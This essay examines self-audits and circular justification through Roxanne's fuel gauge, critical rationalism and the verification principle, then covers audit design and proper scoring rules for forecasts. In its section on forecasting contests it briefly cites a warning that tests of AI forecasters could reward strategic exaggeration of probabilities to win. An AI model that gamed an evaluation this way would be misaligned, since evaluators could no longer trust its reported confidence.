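A team that keeps its own record sheet is assessing its own work, which is hard to avoid because the people who understand a framework well enough to test it are often the people who built it. A *self-applied audit* is a test of a framework that uses the framework's own standards, outputs or staff. Some of these audits would give a good result however bad the framework was, while others could discredit it. Philosophers have worked out much of what they know about this difference by arguing about the example of a fuel gauge.

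### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think that it is reliable or unreliable. On Monday it reads "full". She concludes that the tank is full, puts the two facts together and notes that the gauge was right. On Tuesday it reads "¼", so she concludes that the tank is a quarter full and that the gauge was right again. After many days she has a long list of correct readings, and she infers that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank with a dipstick.

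Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. It is a form of *epistemic circularity*, defending the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that this differs from ordinary circular argument because "the gauge is reliable" isn't one of the premises. That makes it harder to spot. Adler's "thousandfold experience" of cases that fitted his theory was probably a track record of this kind. The builders of the river model would be doing the same if they had no gauge at the bridge and compared their forecasts with river levels calculated by the model itself.

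Vogel meant the example as an objection to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, her gauge, her deductions and her inference from a long track record are all reliable. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she ends up with good reason to trust the gauge, and hardly anyone thinks she does.

### Investigations that can't go badly

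Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, traces one fault in Roxanne's procedure to the fact that she could have known the verdict before she started. He calls an inquiry into a claim a *no-lose investigation* if it meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
2. The investigator knows at the start that, by a particular date, they will have no justification for believing that the claim is false.
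3. The investigator also knows at the start that, if the claim is true, they will have justification for believing it by that date.

If reliabilism is true and Roxanne knows it, she meets all three. She can't predict what the gauge will read each day, but she knows that she will mark every reading as correct.

In Titelbaum's main example, the King of England hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo, on pain of death, to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if the rumour is true and invent convincing ones if it is false. He talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. If the king may believe each story, he may also believe the rumour, since it follows from them. Titelbaum finds this absurd, because nobody should be able to justify a belief by ordering favourable evidence, even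 when the evidence turns out to be true.

Conservation of expected evidence already rules this out for anyone who assigns probabilities to their beliefs. The king was certain to hear such stories whether or not the rumour was true, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Titelbaum's argument is about justification rather than probability, so it also applies to people who don't think of their beliefs as numbers. He relies partly on the principle that an inquiry can support a claim only if it could also have undermined it. He traces this principle through Popper to Francis Bacon.

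He also points to an odd consequence of allowing such inquiries. Suppose the king has to leave the room and will later ask an earl whether the jester told plenty of stories of seduction. The king knows that the earl will say yes, and even how he will say it. If the inquiry could justify the king's belief, the king would have a reason to go and hear the answer, although he would learn nothing from it.

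Titelbaum concludes that a correct theory of justification permits no such investigations, with a few exceptions. Most of these involve people who lose evidence during the investigation. In one of his examples, Luke Skywalker confronts his father to find out whether there is still good in him. If there is, Luke will learn it, and if there isn't, Luke will be dead and won't have justification for believing anything.

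The fixed date in the definition matters too. Someone who checks the positive integers one by one for a certain property will eventually find an example if one exists, but will never establish that none does. The search is reasonable, but it isn't a no-lose investigation, because the searcher can't name a date by which an existing example would have been found.

Philosophers can rule out no-lose investigations in several ways. They can deny that anyone is ever justified in believing anything, or that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to trust basic faculties such as perception without evidence, so they never start with no justification.

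Another option is to hold that people who lack justification for a belief can always tell that they lack it. At the end of her inquiry, Roxanne could then reason that if the gauge were reliable, she would have justification for trusting it by now. If she noticed that she had none, she could conclude that the gauge was unreliable, so her inquiry could count against the gauge after all.

### Does a ban lead to scepticism?

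James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory which rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism, and that people may have to accept bootstrapping to know anything. The difficulty is clearest with the senses. William Alston pointed out that the obvious way to test whether eyesight is reliable is to check how many of a sample of things people have seen were really there, which means looking again. If Roxanne isn't allowed to use her gauge to show that the gauge is reliable, it is hard to see how anyone can use their eyes to show that their eyesight is.

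A stricter rule would let people trust a source only after they have established that it is reliable. They would need a second source to establish that, a third to check the second, and so on. Since nobody has an endless supply of sources, they would eventually have to return to one they had already used.

Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, thinks a reliabilist can accept the ban at a lower price. Bootstrapping endorses broken gauges as readily as working ones, so it often leads to false beliefs and is itself an unreliable process. A reliabilist who rejects it can still say that people's ordinary beliefs about the world are justified, because those beliefs need only come from reliable processes. What the reliabilist gives up is an answer to the further sceptic who doubts that people are justified in believing that their beliefs are justified. Briesen considers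 this an acceptable loss. (Critics of reliabilism will ask who decides whether to count Roxanne's reasoning as "bootstrapping" or as "reading a working gauge", and Briesen admits that reliabilists still owe them an answer.)

The choice is less stark for most frameworks. People have no substitute for their senses as a whole, but Roxanne can buy a dipstick and the town can put a gauge on the bridge. Defenders who say that only their framework can judge itself want it treated the way people treat perception. Alston noticed that a crystal-ball gazer could ask for the same treatment. If crystal balls are reliable, using one to check their record will show that they are, but this doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust them.

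Jonathan Weisberg tried to identify the step at which Roxanne goes wrong. Under his No-Feedback rule, roughly, people can't use conclusions they inferred from their evidence to argue for something the evidence wouldn't support on its own. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings, such as "full", "¼" and "½". The list by itself gives no reason to think the gauge is reliable. It seems to give one only when she adds the fuel levels she inferred from the readings. According to Briesen, Weisberg's rule blocks her final step, from the track record to the gauge's reliability.

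In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) call Weisberg's blanket rejection of such reasoning "unwarranted and unwelcome". Drawing on an older debate in the philosophy of science, they argue that more modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's reasoning. They cite, among other works, Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980), which argues that scientists routinely use one part of a theory to calculate the quantities with which they test another part, and that this is legitimate as long as the data could have produced a conflict.

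The river model could face such a test. Its equations contain a number for the roughness of the riverbed, which nobody can measure directly. The builders can calculate it from how fast the March flood travelled between two gauges, and again from the June flood. Both calculations use the model's own equations, but the two answers could still disagree, whereas Roxanne's figures never could have. Suppose the answers would match 90% of the time if the equations were sound and 20% of the time if they weren't. A match would then have a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Both sides of the dispute could probably accept this check, since the travel times are evidence in their own right.

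### Knights, knaves and fools

Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that the mistake is to trust an unverified source on any subject, and that asking a source about its own reliability poses no special problem. On this view, Roxanne goes wrong on Monday morning, when she believes that the tank is full.

Many philosophers would let her believe that and object to a later step in her reasoning. Barnett shows why this is difficult. If the gauge has five possible readings and shows one at random, its chance of being right ten days in a row is about 1 in 10 million. So if Roxanne is entitled to believe that all ten readings were correct, she can hardly stay neutral about whether the gauge works. One possible reply, borrowed from the paradox of the preface, is that she may believe each reading without believing all ten together. But small risks of error add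 up to a large one only over many readings, and a random gauge would almost never get even ten right in a row.

Barnett proposes instead that people should trust a source only as far as its *expected reliability*, which is the average of the ways it might perform, weighted by how probable each one is. If Roxanne gives a 50% chance that the gauge is always right and a 50% chance that it picks readings at random, its expected reliability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. If she has no other information about her fuel, she should therefore be 60% sure on Monday that the tank is full. She is 50% sure that the gauge works, so after ten days she should be almost exactly 50% sure that it has a perfect record, and the record gives her no new information about its reliability.

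If an accurate dipstick agreed with the gauge on Monday, she should become 83% sure that the gauge works, and if it disagreed, she would know that the gauge was broken.

Defenders of a good framework can make a subtler version of Roxanne's mistake. In another example, Charles knows that his barometer is equally likely to be 95% reliable or perfect. He is right to believe its readings, since its expected reliability is 97.5%. But he rounds that up to 100% and treats each reading as certain. That alone leads him to find, after a hundred days, that the barometer has never been wrong, and to decide that it must be perfect.

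Some sources can also answer questions about themselves. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer yes-or-no questions correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. A visitor called Raymond meets an islander and asks, "Are you a knight?" A knight will say yes, and so will a knave, because the correct answer for a knave is no. A fool has a 50% chance of saying yes. If Raymond initially thinks each type is equally likely, his probabilities should change as follows.

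| Islander | Before asking | Chance of saying "I am a knight" | After "I am a knight" | After "I am not a knight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Knave | 1/3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fool | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |

The favourable answer raises the probability that the islander is a knight only from 0.33 to 0.4, and does the same for a knave. The unfavourable answer proves that he is a fool, so Raymond can learn far more from it, though he will hear it only one time in six.

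Neither answer gives Raymond any reason to trust the islander on other subjects, such as whether it will rain. The islander's expected reliability was 50% before Raymond asked. After "I am a knight" it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, which is still 50%. A fool's reliability is also 50%.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man was honest by asking him. Keith DeRose, defending Descartes's attempt to vindicate reason by reasoning, replied that people who use a faculty to examine itself may discover that it is unreliable, so a good result needn't be worthless. Both have a point. When someone on the island says "I am a knight", that is some evidence that he isn't a fool, but no evidence that he is a knight rather than a knave. Descartes worried that a demon might have designed his reason to mislead him, which would make his reason a knave.

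A self-report is stronger evidence if the island has only knights and fools. Another visitor, Carol, thinks each type is equally likely. An islander tells her that his neighbour is a knight and then that he is one himself. She should be 75% sure about the neighbour but only 67% sure about the speaker. Fools who are wrong about themselves always claim to be knights, while their errors about other people go both ways. Barnett treats this as ordinary selection bias, whose strength and direction depend on the population. If only one islander in five were a knight, the speaker's claim about himself would be slightly more credible than his claim about his neighbour (33% against 27%).

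This supports Barnett's view that circularity is not a separate defect. But he sets aside the tendency to overrate one's own abilities, which may be the biggest problem with real frameworks. Suppose the river model's builders audit it themselves, and they have a 30% chance of reporting a serious fault if the model is unsound and a 1% chance of reporting one by mistake if it is sound. A council that starts out 50% sure of the model should become 59% sure after a clean report and only 3% sure after a bad one, so an in-house audit is useful mainly because it might report a fault.

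### The paradox of critical rationalism

A framework's general principles can apply to themselves, even if nobody intended it. In 1945, Popper gave the example of the principle that people should discard any assumption that argument or experience can't support. Only somebody who already respects argument and experience will be persuaded by them, so they can't support the principle without begging the question. Anyone who follows the principle therefore has to discard it too.

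Popper's own *critical rationalism* admitted that it rested on a kind of faith in reason. His student W. W. Bartley thought this gave irrationalists an excuse, since anyone could answer that if rationalists were allowed one unsupported commitment, so was everyone else. In 1962 Bartley proposed *comprehensively critical rationalism*, whose followers justify nothing and hold all their positions open to criticism, including this one. It is an attractive position, but Bartley himself, prompted by John Post, set out an argument that it refutes itself. Cíntora (2004), in *Miller's Defence of Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, quotes it, and it runs like this:

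1. Claim A is that all positions are open to criticism.
2. A is a position, so it implies claim B, that A is open to criticism.
3. If a criticism shows that B is false, A must be false too, because A implies B.
4. But an argument which shows that A is false is a successful criticism of A. It proves that A was open to criticism, so B is true.
5. Any successful criticism of B would therefore show that B is true, so no criticism of B can succeed.
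6. B is therefore not open to criticism, and A, which says that everything is, must be false.

Post had a more formal version. *The retreat to commitment* (Jlsperanza, 2015), a message to a philosophy mailing list, gives extracts from Bartley's discussion of it. Post starts with the claim that every rational statement people hold without inferring it from others is open to criticism. He adds a second claim, that the first is itself open to criticism. He then assumes that any criticism of the second claim would also be a criticism of the first. He also assumes that no criticism of the first could count against the second, because it would be an example of the first claim being open to criticism. Together these assumptions mean that nothing could be a criticism of the second claim. Post concludes that theories of this type must either contradict themselves or leave out some of the statements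 they were meant to cover.

John Watkins, another philosopher in Popper's circle, objected that defenders of Bartley's position were bound to win, since the better a criticism was, the more clearly it showed that the position was open to criticism. He thought the position was false rather than paradoxical, because its followers had to accept at least one claim that nobody could criticise.

Bartley replied that Post's result came entirely from his two assumptions, which would produce it whatever the claims were about. He also denied that "open to criticism" means "possibly false". Some positions, such as the truths of arithmetic, couldn't be false, but people can still examine the arguments for them. He added that even if somebody did turn B into a dogma, it would have too little content to justify any other belief.

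David Miller defended the theory by arguing that only the positions people adopt need to be open to criticism, and that B is merely a consequence of A. Testable claims often have untestable consequences. "There is a white raven in this cage" is easy to refute, but it implies "There are white ravens", Popper's example of an irrefutable claim. Cíntora objects that Miller gives no general way to tell a position from a mere consequence, and that the distinction looks like a device for avoiding the paradox. Miller is right about consequences, but the objection still has force, because Bartley's theory differed from Popper's in that it was supposed to apply to itself. If its followers exempt B, irrationalists can ask to exempt something too.

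Miloš Taliga proposed a simpler solution in the journal *Synthese* in 2022. The paradox depends on equating criticism with successful refutation, but critics can argue that a claim is false and be wrong. So even if every criticism of B must fail, people can still criticise it, and the last step of the argument doesn't follow. Taliga also points out that if only refutable claims were open to criticism, no true claim could be. He restates the proposal in *On comprehensively critical rationalism, relativism, and fake criticism* (2026), where a claim is open to criticism if people can derive consequences from it and find out whether these conflict with things they value, such as truth or justice.

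Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, accepts that this removes the paradox but thinks it is too permissive. A creationist could compare a literal reading of Genesis with the scientific evidence, invent an excuse for every conflict and declare that the belief had survived severe criticism. The creationist's own values might rank agreement with the Bible above avoiding excuses. Taliga answers that this is fake criticism, because real critics try to refute the view they examine and must first accept certain norms, such as stating an opponent's case fairly.

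That is a reasonable answer, but it moves the test from the principle to the conduct of the people who hold it. An outsider has to watch what they do, because almost anyone can say they are open to criticism, just as almost any author can admit to errors. Cíntora quotes Lakatos's remark that the basic weakness of Bartley's position is "its emptiness", since it doesn't specify what form the criticism might take. On Taliga's reading, Bartley's principle passes its own test. But the test is so easy that passing it gives nobody a reason to adopt the principle.

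### Self-tests that could fail

The philosophers of the Vienna Circle, who wanted to rid philosophy of metaphysics in the 1920s and 1930s, held the *verification principle*. It says that a sentence can be meaningful about the world only if observations could help show whether it is true. The only other meaningful sentences are those that are true or false by definition, as in logic and mathematics. Critics asked which kind of sentence the principle itself was. No observation seems to bear on it, and it doesn't look true by definition, so it appears to be meaningless by its own standard.

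A. J. Ayer, who had made the principle famous in English, answered in 1946 that he intended it as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. Rudolf Carnap likewise came to treat such principles as proposals for how to use language. This removes the contradiction but weakens the principle, which was supposed to show metaphysicians that they were talking nonsense, because metaphysicians can reject a proposal. Popper avoided the problem by offering falsifiability as a convention for marking off science, not as a test of meaning. People learned something important about the principle because its self-test went badly.

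In a 1971 essay, Lakatos proposed testing theories of scientific method against the history of science. If episodes that leading scientists regard as great achievements violate a method's rules, that counts against the method. He first applied Popper's standards to Popper's own method. Strict falsificationists would have told astronomers to give up Newton's theory over Mercury's orbit, but most scientists think the astronomers were right to keep it. Popper's method therefore conflicts with the historical record, and by its own rules it should be rejected.

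Lakatos then judged his own method by its own standard. He argued that it was progressive because it could explain more of what scientists had done as rational and led historians to notice facts they would otherwise have missed. The method could have failed this test if historians had found, for example, that successful scientists usually dropped a theory at its first clear failure, or that most great discoveries came from programmes he would have called degenerating.

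But Lakatos had too much control over the evidence. He chose the episodes, and he suggested that historians could tell the story as it should have happened and use footnotes to say how actual history "misbehaved". Thomas Kuhn, whose rival account of science was one of those being tested, complained that this was philosophy with made-up examples. If philosophers may correct the history before comparing it with their theory, they are in Roxanne's position. A fairer test would be to choose twenty episodes at random and have historians describe them without knowing which theory was being tested.

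### Designing an informative audit

The same reasoning applies when the town council commissions an audit of the river model. Suppose the council is 50% sure that the model is sound. A sound model will certainly pass the audit, and an unsound one has a 20% chance of passing by luck. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the council should become 83% sure that the model is sound.

The first thing that can ruin such an audit is a pass mark that almost any model can reach. If an unsound model would pass 95% of the time, a pass raises the council's confidence only from 50% to 51%. The builders may not realise how lenient their test is, but the council can find out by running it on models known to be bad, such as a version the builders have abandoned or one that predicts the same river level every day. If those pass, the council should change the test before anyone sees the real model's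 score.

A second danger is a yardstick that shares the framework's faults. Titelbaum notes that philosophers often tell Roxanne to make an "independent" check without explaining what that means. For an audit, it should mean that when the framework is wrong, the yardstick doesn't tend to be wrong in the same way. A dipstick isn't independent if a mechanic marked its scale by looking at the gauge. If the builders compare their model with another that uses the same rainfall figures, an error in the figures could make both wrong. Suppose any fault in the river model has a 50% chance of also being in the other model, and the two are certain to agree when it is. An unsound model then passes 60% of the time instead of 20%, and a pass should make the council only 63% sure that the model is sound. The builders can still do the audit themselves, as long as they compare their forecasts with a gauge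 whose readings they can't influence.

Even a strict and independent audit can mislead the council if the builders decide afterwards whether to publish it. Suppose they run five separate audits and release one that the model passed. An unsound model has a 67% chance of passing at least one of the five, so the council should be about 60% sure that the model is sound, instead of 83%. If the council had seen all five, it would have known from a single failure that the model was unsound.

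The builders can prevent this by announcing the audit in advance and promising to publish the result on 1 March, whatever it is. Missing that deadline would then be evidence against the model. If builders with a sound model miss the date 5% of the time, and builders with an unsound one miss it 60% of the time, a council that was 50% sure the model was sound should be only 8% sure after a missed deadline.

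## Scoring rules that make empty hedging costly

An audit of the river model shows the council whether the model is sound. If the council also wants to know whether the builders' warnings about the model are any good, it needs to score those warnings in a way that gives the builders no reason to write anything except what they believe. Meteorologists found such a scoring method in 1950, and the same mathematics shows what is wrong with claiming success whichever way a prediction turns out.

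### Turning a warning into a scorable forecast

Nobody can score the warning "the model may struggle during snowmelt" until the model's builders name an event, a probability, a date and someone to decide what happened. They could write, "There is a 30% chance that our prediction for the river's height at noon on 14 April will miss by more than 5%. The water authority will read the gauge and announce the result the next day."

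Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, wrote 8,041 questions of this kind to train and test language models. One was whether an official report for March 2026 would show that American consumer prices had risen at least 4.0% in a year. A separate resolver decided each answer from later news without seeing the forecast, and the researchers threw out questions with no clear answer. The town needs the same separation, because builders who judge their own misses may decide that 5.2% is near enough to 5%.

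Setting a date matters for honesty as well as clarity. Suppose the council asks when the model will next fail badly, and pays the builders for a good answer only after the failure. Hoga and Lehmann show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) that this encourages dishonest forecasts when forecasters prefer to be paid sooner. They also find strong evidence from a forecasting tournament that people respond to this incentive, so existing forecasts of such events probably make early dates look too likely. If the council instead asks whether the model will fail by 30 June, and pays on 30 June whatever happens, the builders can't bring the payment forward.

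### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system". Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the marks than to analyse the weather. The score he proposed is now the most widely used one. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result:

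Brier score = (r − x)²

Here r is the probability that the forecaster reports, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast gets 0 and the worst possible one gets 1. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the main alternative, the *logarithmic score*, in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores as written here, though some authors reverse the signs.

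| Reported chance of a miss | Brier, if the model misses | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if the model misses | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

An engineer who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. One who gives 90% to the result they expect, and is right nine times in ten, averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Rounding every 90% up to 100% raises that average only to 0.10, but it makes the logarithmic score infinite at the first mistake.

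### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is *strictly proper* if they would expect a worse one. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose an engineer believes that the chance of a miss is p and reports r. The expected score is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which is the same as:

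(r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The engineer can't change p(1 − p), since it doesn't contain the report r. The other part is a square, so its minimum is zero, reached only when r = p. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a test for AI forecasters, relies on this result. It contrasts this approach with judging forecasters by their betting profits, which they can increase by staking a lot on near-certainties even if they predict nothing well.

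It might seem simpler to skip the squaring and use the plain difference between forecast and result, but this *absolute-error score* is improper. The expected score is then:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p)

This is a straight line in r, so anyone who thinks a miss is less likely than not does best by reporting 0%, and anyone who thinks it more likely than not does best by reporting 100%. An engineer who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and a better score of 0.30 for reporting 0%. A town that used this rule would reward its engineers for suppressing every warning below 50%. Under the Brier score, reporting 0% instead of 30% worsens the engineer's expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

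The flaw can also put a worse forecaster first. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a test with five invented forecasters, designed to differ in skill. Two strictly proper scores ranked them as expected. A linear score, closely related to absolute error, ranked "PessimisticPenny" first, ahead of the better "HighInfoHannah".

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of the general idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. McCarthy described every proper score as coming from a convex (bowl-shaped) function, and the statistician Leonard Savage developed this description in 1971. There are therefore infinitely many proper scores. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) extended the result from a fixed list of outcomes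 to almost anything that might be forecast, and the 2007 version became the standard reference.

### A score that is the same whatever happens

Suppose a framework's defenders give themselves one point when a predicted failure happens, because they warned everyone, and one point when it doesn't, because the framework did even better than they had hoped. Their expected number of points is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1

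This result doesn't depend on the truth about the river or on what the defenders know about it. An engineer who has studied the river for twenty years and one who draws numbers from a hat each get one point per prediction. Even after a thousand predictions they are tied, so an outsider can't tell from the scores which of them to listen to.

A constant score like this is proper, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* before setting such scores aside. An honest forecaster loses nothing under it, but neither does a liar, so it isn't strictly proper. Defenders who say that their way of counting leaves them free to be honest are therefore making a weak claim.

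The engineer who always reports 50% also gets the same score every time, but by choice. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out that luck can't affect such a forecaster's score. The engineer receives a penalty of 0.25 on every question, and could lower the average penalty by learning something about the river.

The same reasoning separates honest hedging from empty hedging. An engineer who sincerely says 30% is hedging in the everyday sense, though not in the meteorologists' sense, which covers only reports that differ from the forecaster's real belief. The Brier score penalizes this honest hedge. If 30% is right, the penalty averages 0.21, and only better information can reduce it.

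"It may happen" can't be scored until someone turns it into a number. If the builders choose that number after seeing the result, they can pick between 17% and 89%, both of which people have taken "possible" to mean. They can claim 89% when the model fails, for a score of 0.01, and 17% when it doesn't, for a score of 0.03, where lower is better. If the model fails 30% of the time, they average about 0.02. A colleague who correctly wrote "30%" every time would look far worse, with an average of 0.21.

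The council can prevent this by announcing that it will read any warning without a number as 50%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test in which language models answer multiple-choice questions and state how likely they are to be right, similarly counts a refusal to answer as a random choice among the four options with 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make the models that refuse most often on hard questions look better than they are.

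### Beating someone who only knows the base rate

An average Brier score of 0.09 may be worthless, even though it sounds good. Suppose the river model misses by more than 5% on one day in ten. A clerk who knows only this about rivers can report a 10% chance of a miss every morning. The clerk's average score will also be 0.09 (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01).

The overall frequency of an event is its *base rate*, and someone who always quotes a base rate of b will average b(1 − b). A *skill score* measures how far a forecaster improves on that:

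skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ base-rate score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, the clerk has 0, and anyone who does worse than the clerk has a negative skill.

Suppose the builders report a 40% chance of a miss on 20 days of snowmelt and 2.5% on 80 other days. The model misses on eight of the snowmelt days and two of the others. The builders' average score is 0.0675, so their skill is 1 − 0.0675/0.09, or 25%. They evidently know something the clerk doesn't about when their model fails.

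A self-forecast has to beat the clerk's because anyone can count past failures without understanding the framework. Builders who correctly predict only the overall rate, one miss in ten, will tie with the clerk. That rate may still help the town plan, but repeating a known record is no evidence that the builders know why the model goes wrong.

Brier made a similar comparison. Ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his original scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The forecasters' skill was therefore about 55%. This slightly understates their skill, since nobody could have known beforehand that it would rain on 30% of the occasions. Someone who always forecast a long-run average of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44.

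The council should fix the base rate in advance, using data from earlier years, because the skill score then stays proper, as Jolliffe and Stephenson explain in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. If the council calculates the base rate from the same days as the forecasts, the builders can gain a little by misreporting, although this advantage disappears as the number of forecasts grows. MacKay adds that forecasters who faced events with different base rates can't be compared fairly, so a skill of 25% on this river doesn't mean the same as 25% on another.

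A weak baseline can make a model's confidence estimates look more informative than they are. *ConfidenceBench* compares its models with a guesser who picks one of four answers at random, states 25% confidence, and has an expected score of 0.1875 (lower is better). A model that gets 95% of its answers right and always states 95% confidence would score 0.0475, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A test of whether a model can identify its own errors needs a baseline that always states the model's overall success rate as its confidence.

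### When the two scores disagree

Someone who knows the true probabilities will rank first under every proper score in the long run. Real forecasters are imperfect, and different proper scores can rank them differently. Suppose two engineers forecast the same 20 days, and the model misses badly on one of those days.

| Engineer's forecast every day | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
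|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of a miss | 0.050 | 0.346 |
| 20% chance of a miss | 0.070 | 0.292 |

The engineer who said 0.1% gets the better Brier score, because that forecast was nearly perfect on 19 of the 20 days. The engineer who said 20% gets the better logarithmic score, because that rule penalises being almost certain and wrong much more heavily. A town that uses these forecasts to decide when to evacuate people should probably judge them by the logarithmic score, but one surprise in 20 days may not matter so much to a town that only uses them to schedule ferries.

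MacKay gives an example with three possible outcomes, a football match between Brazil and Ghana. One person gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% for a draw and 20% for a loss. Another says 55%, 45% and 0%. Brazil wins, and the first person gets the better Brier score even though the second gave the win a higher probability. This happens because the Brier score also depends on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability between the two results that didn't happen. MacKay finds this rather unfair. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so it favours the second person.

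Waghmare and Ziegel say that such disagreements can persist even with unlimited data, and that people have to choose a score that suits their purpose. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives an example in which one series of forecasts beats another by a required margin under the Brier score but not under another proper score.

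The choice of scoring rule can also affect how forecasters learn. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model with five proper scores as rewards, then tested them on 965 new questions. The copies trained with the Brier and logarithmic scores each did best on the score they were trained with, but the margins were tiny (0.1648 against 0.1653 on the Brier score), so the order of those two may not mean much. The copy trained with a rule most sensitive to forecasts near 50% had a noticeably worse Brier score of 0.173, though this was still better than the untrained model's 0.186. About 28.5% of the events happened, so forecasting 28.5% every time would have scored 0.204. Relative to that baseline, the copy trained with the Brier score had a skill of about 19%, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

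Rare failures may need their own scoring rule. For earthquakes, MacKay suggests a reward of 1 − r, where r is the forecast probability, plus the natural logarithm of r if an earthquake happens. A forecaster who normally says one in a million loses about a tenth of the usual reward by raising the forecast to one in ten. If an earthquake does happen, the extra penalty is only 2.3 instead of 13.8. Builders who fear a rare but disastrous failure of their model could agree to be scored the same way. The council should choose its scoring rule before the forecasts begin.

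### Prizes for the best score

The proof that a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts assumes that forecasters want the best expected score. When a council will adopt only one river model, the forecasters are in a contest and want to finish first, so the proof doesn't apply.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, imagine two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they believe has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 80% by their own estimate.

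Real contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to predict basketball results. He modelled the other entries as well as the games, then looked for the submission most likely to win a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest admitting to a similar strategy, and warns that tests of AI forecasters could reward the same behaviour.

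The problem gets worse in large contests. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), once there are enough contestants, the best strategy is to report only 0% or 100%. Someone with accurate probabilities would use them to draw one set of results at random and then predict that set with complete confidence. The winner may be very skilled, but an outsider can learn almost nothing about the real probabilities from their entry.

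MacKay saw the opposite distortion in a World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York's mathematics department. He was leading with a few games left, and to protect his lead he switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He won by 0.002, but he reckons that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is over 0.02. Even over 100 questions, someone who says 60% when the true probability is always 50% has a 16% chance of beating, by luck, a forecaster who knows the truth. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%.

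Collecting every forecast before the first result stops people from adjusting to the rankings, but it doesn't stop them from exaggerating at the start. Paying everyone in proportion to their score prevents that exaggeration, but adding a bonus for passing a threshold would bring it back. Witkowski and colleagues prove that when there is only one prize, no deterministic rule for picking the winner can always give people a strict incentive to be honest. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning.

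With two contestants, for example, each could have a 50% chance of winning, adjusted by half the difference between their Brier scores. If they report 80% and 90% and the event happens, the one who said 90% wins with a probability of only 51.5%. A town might well object to choosing its flood model by something so close to a coin toss. Another version from Witkowski and colleagues, for many independent events, runs a lottery on each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

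### Forecasts that change their own outcome

McCarthy (1956) assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. This assumption often doesn't hold when people forecast the fate of their own work. A model's builders can affect whether it fails, and predicting that critics will be hostile may provoke their hostility, an example of what Popper called the "Oedipus effect".

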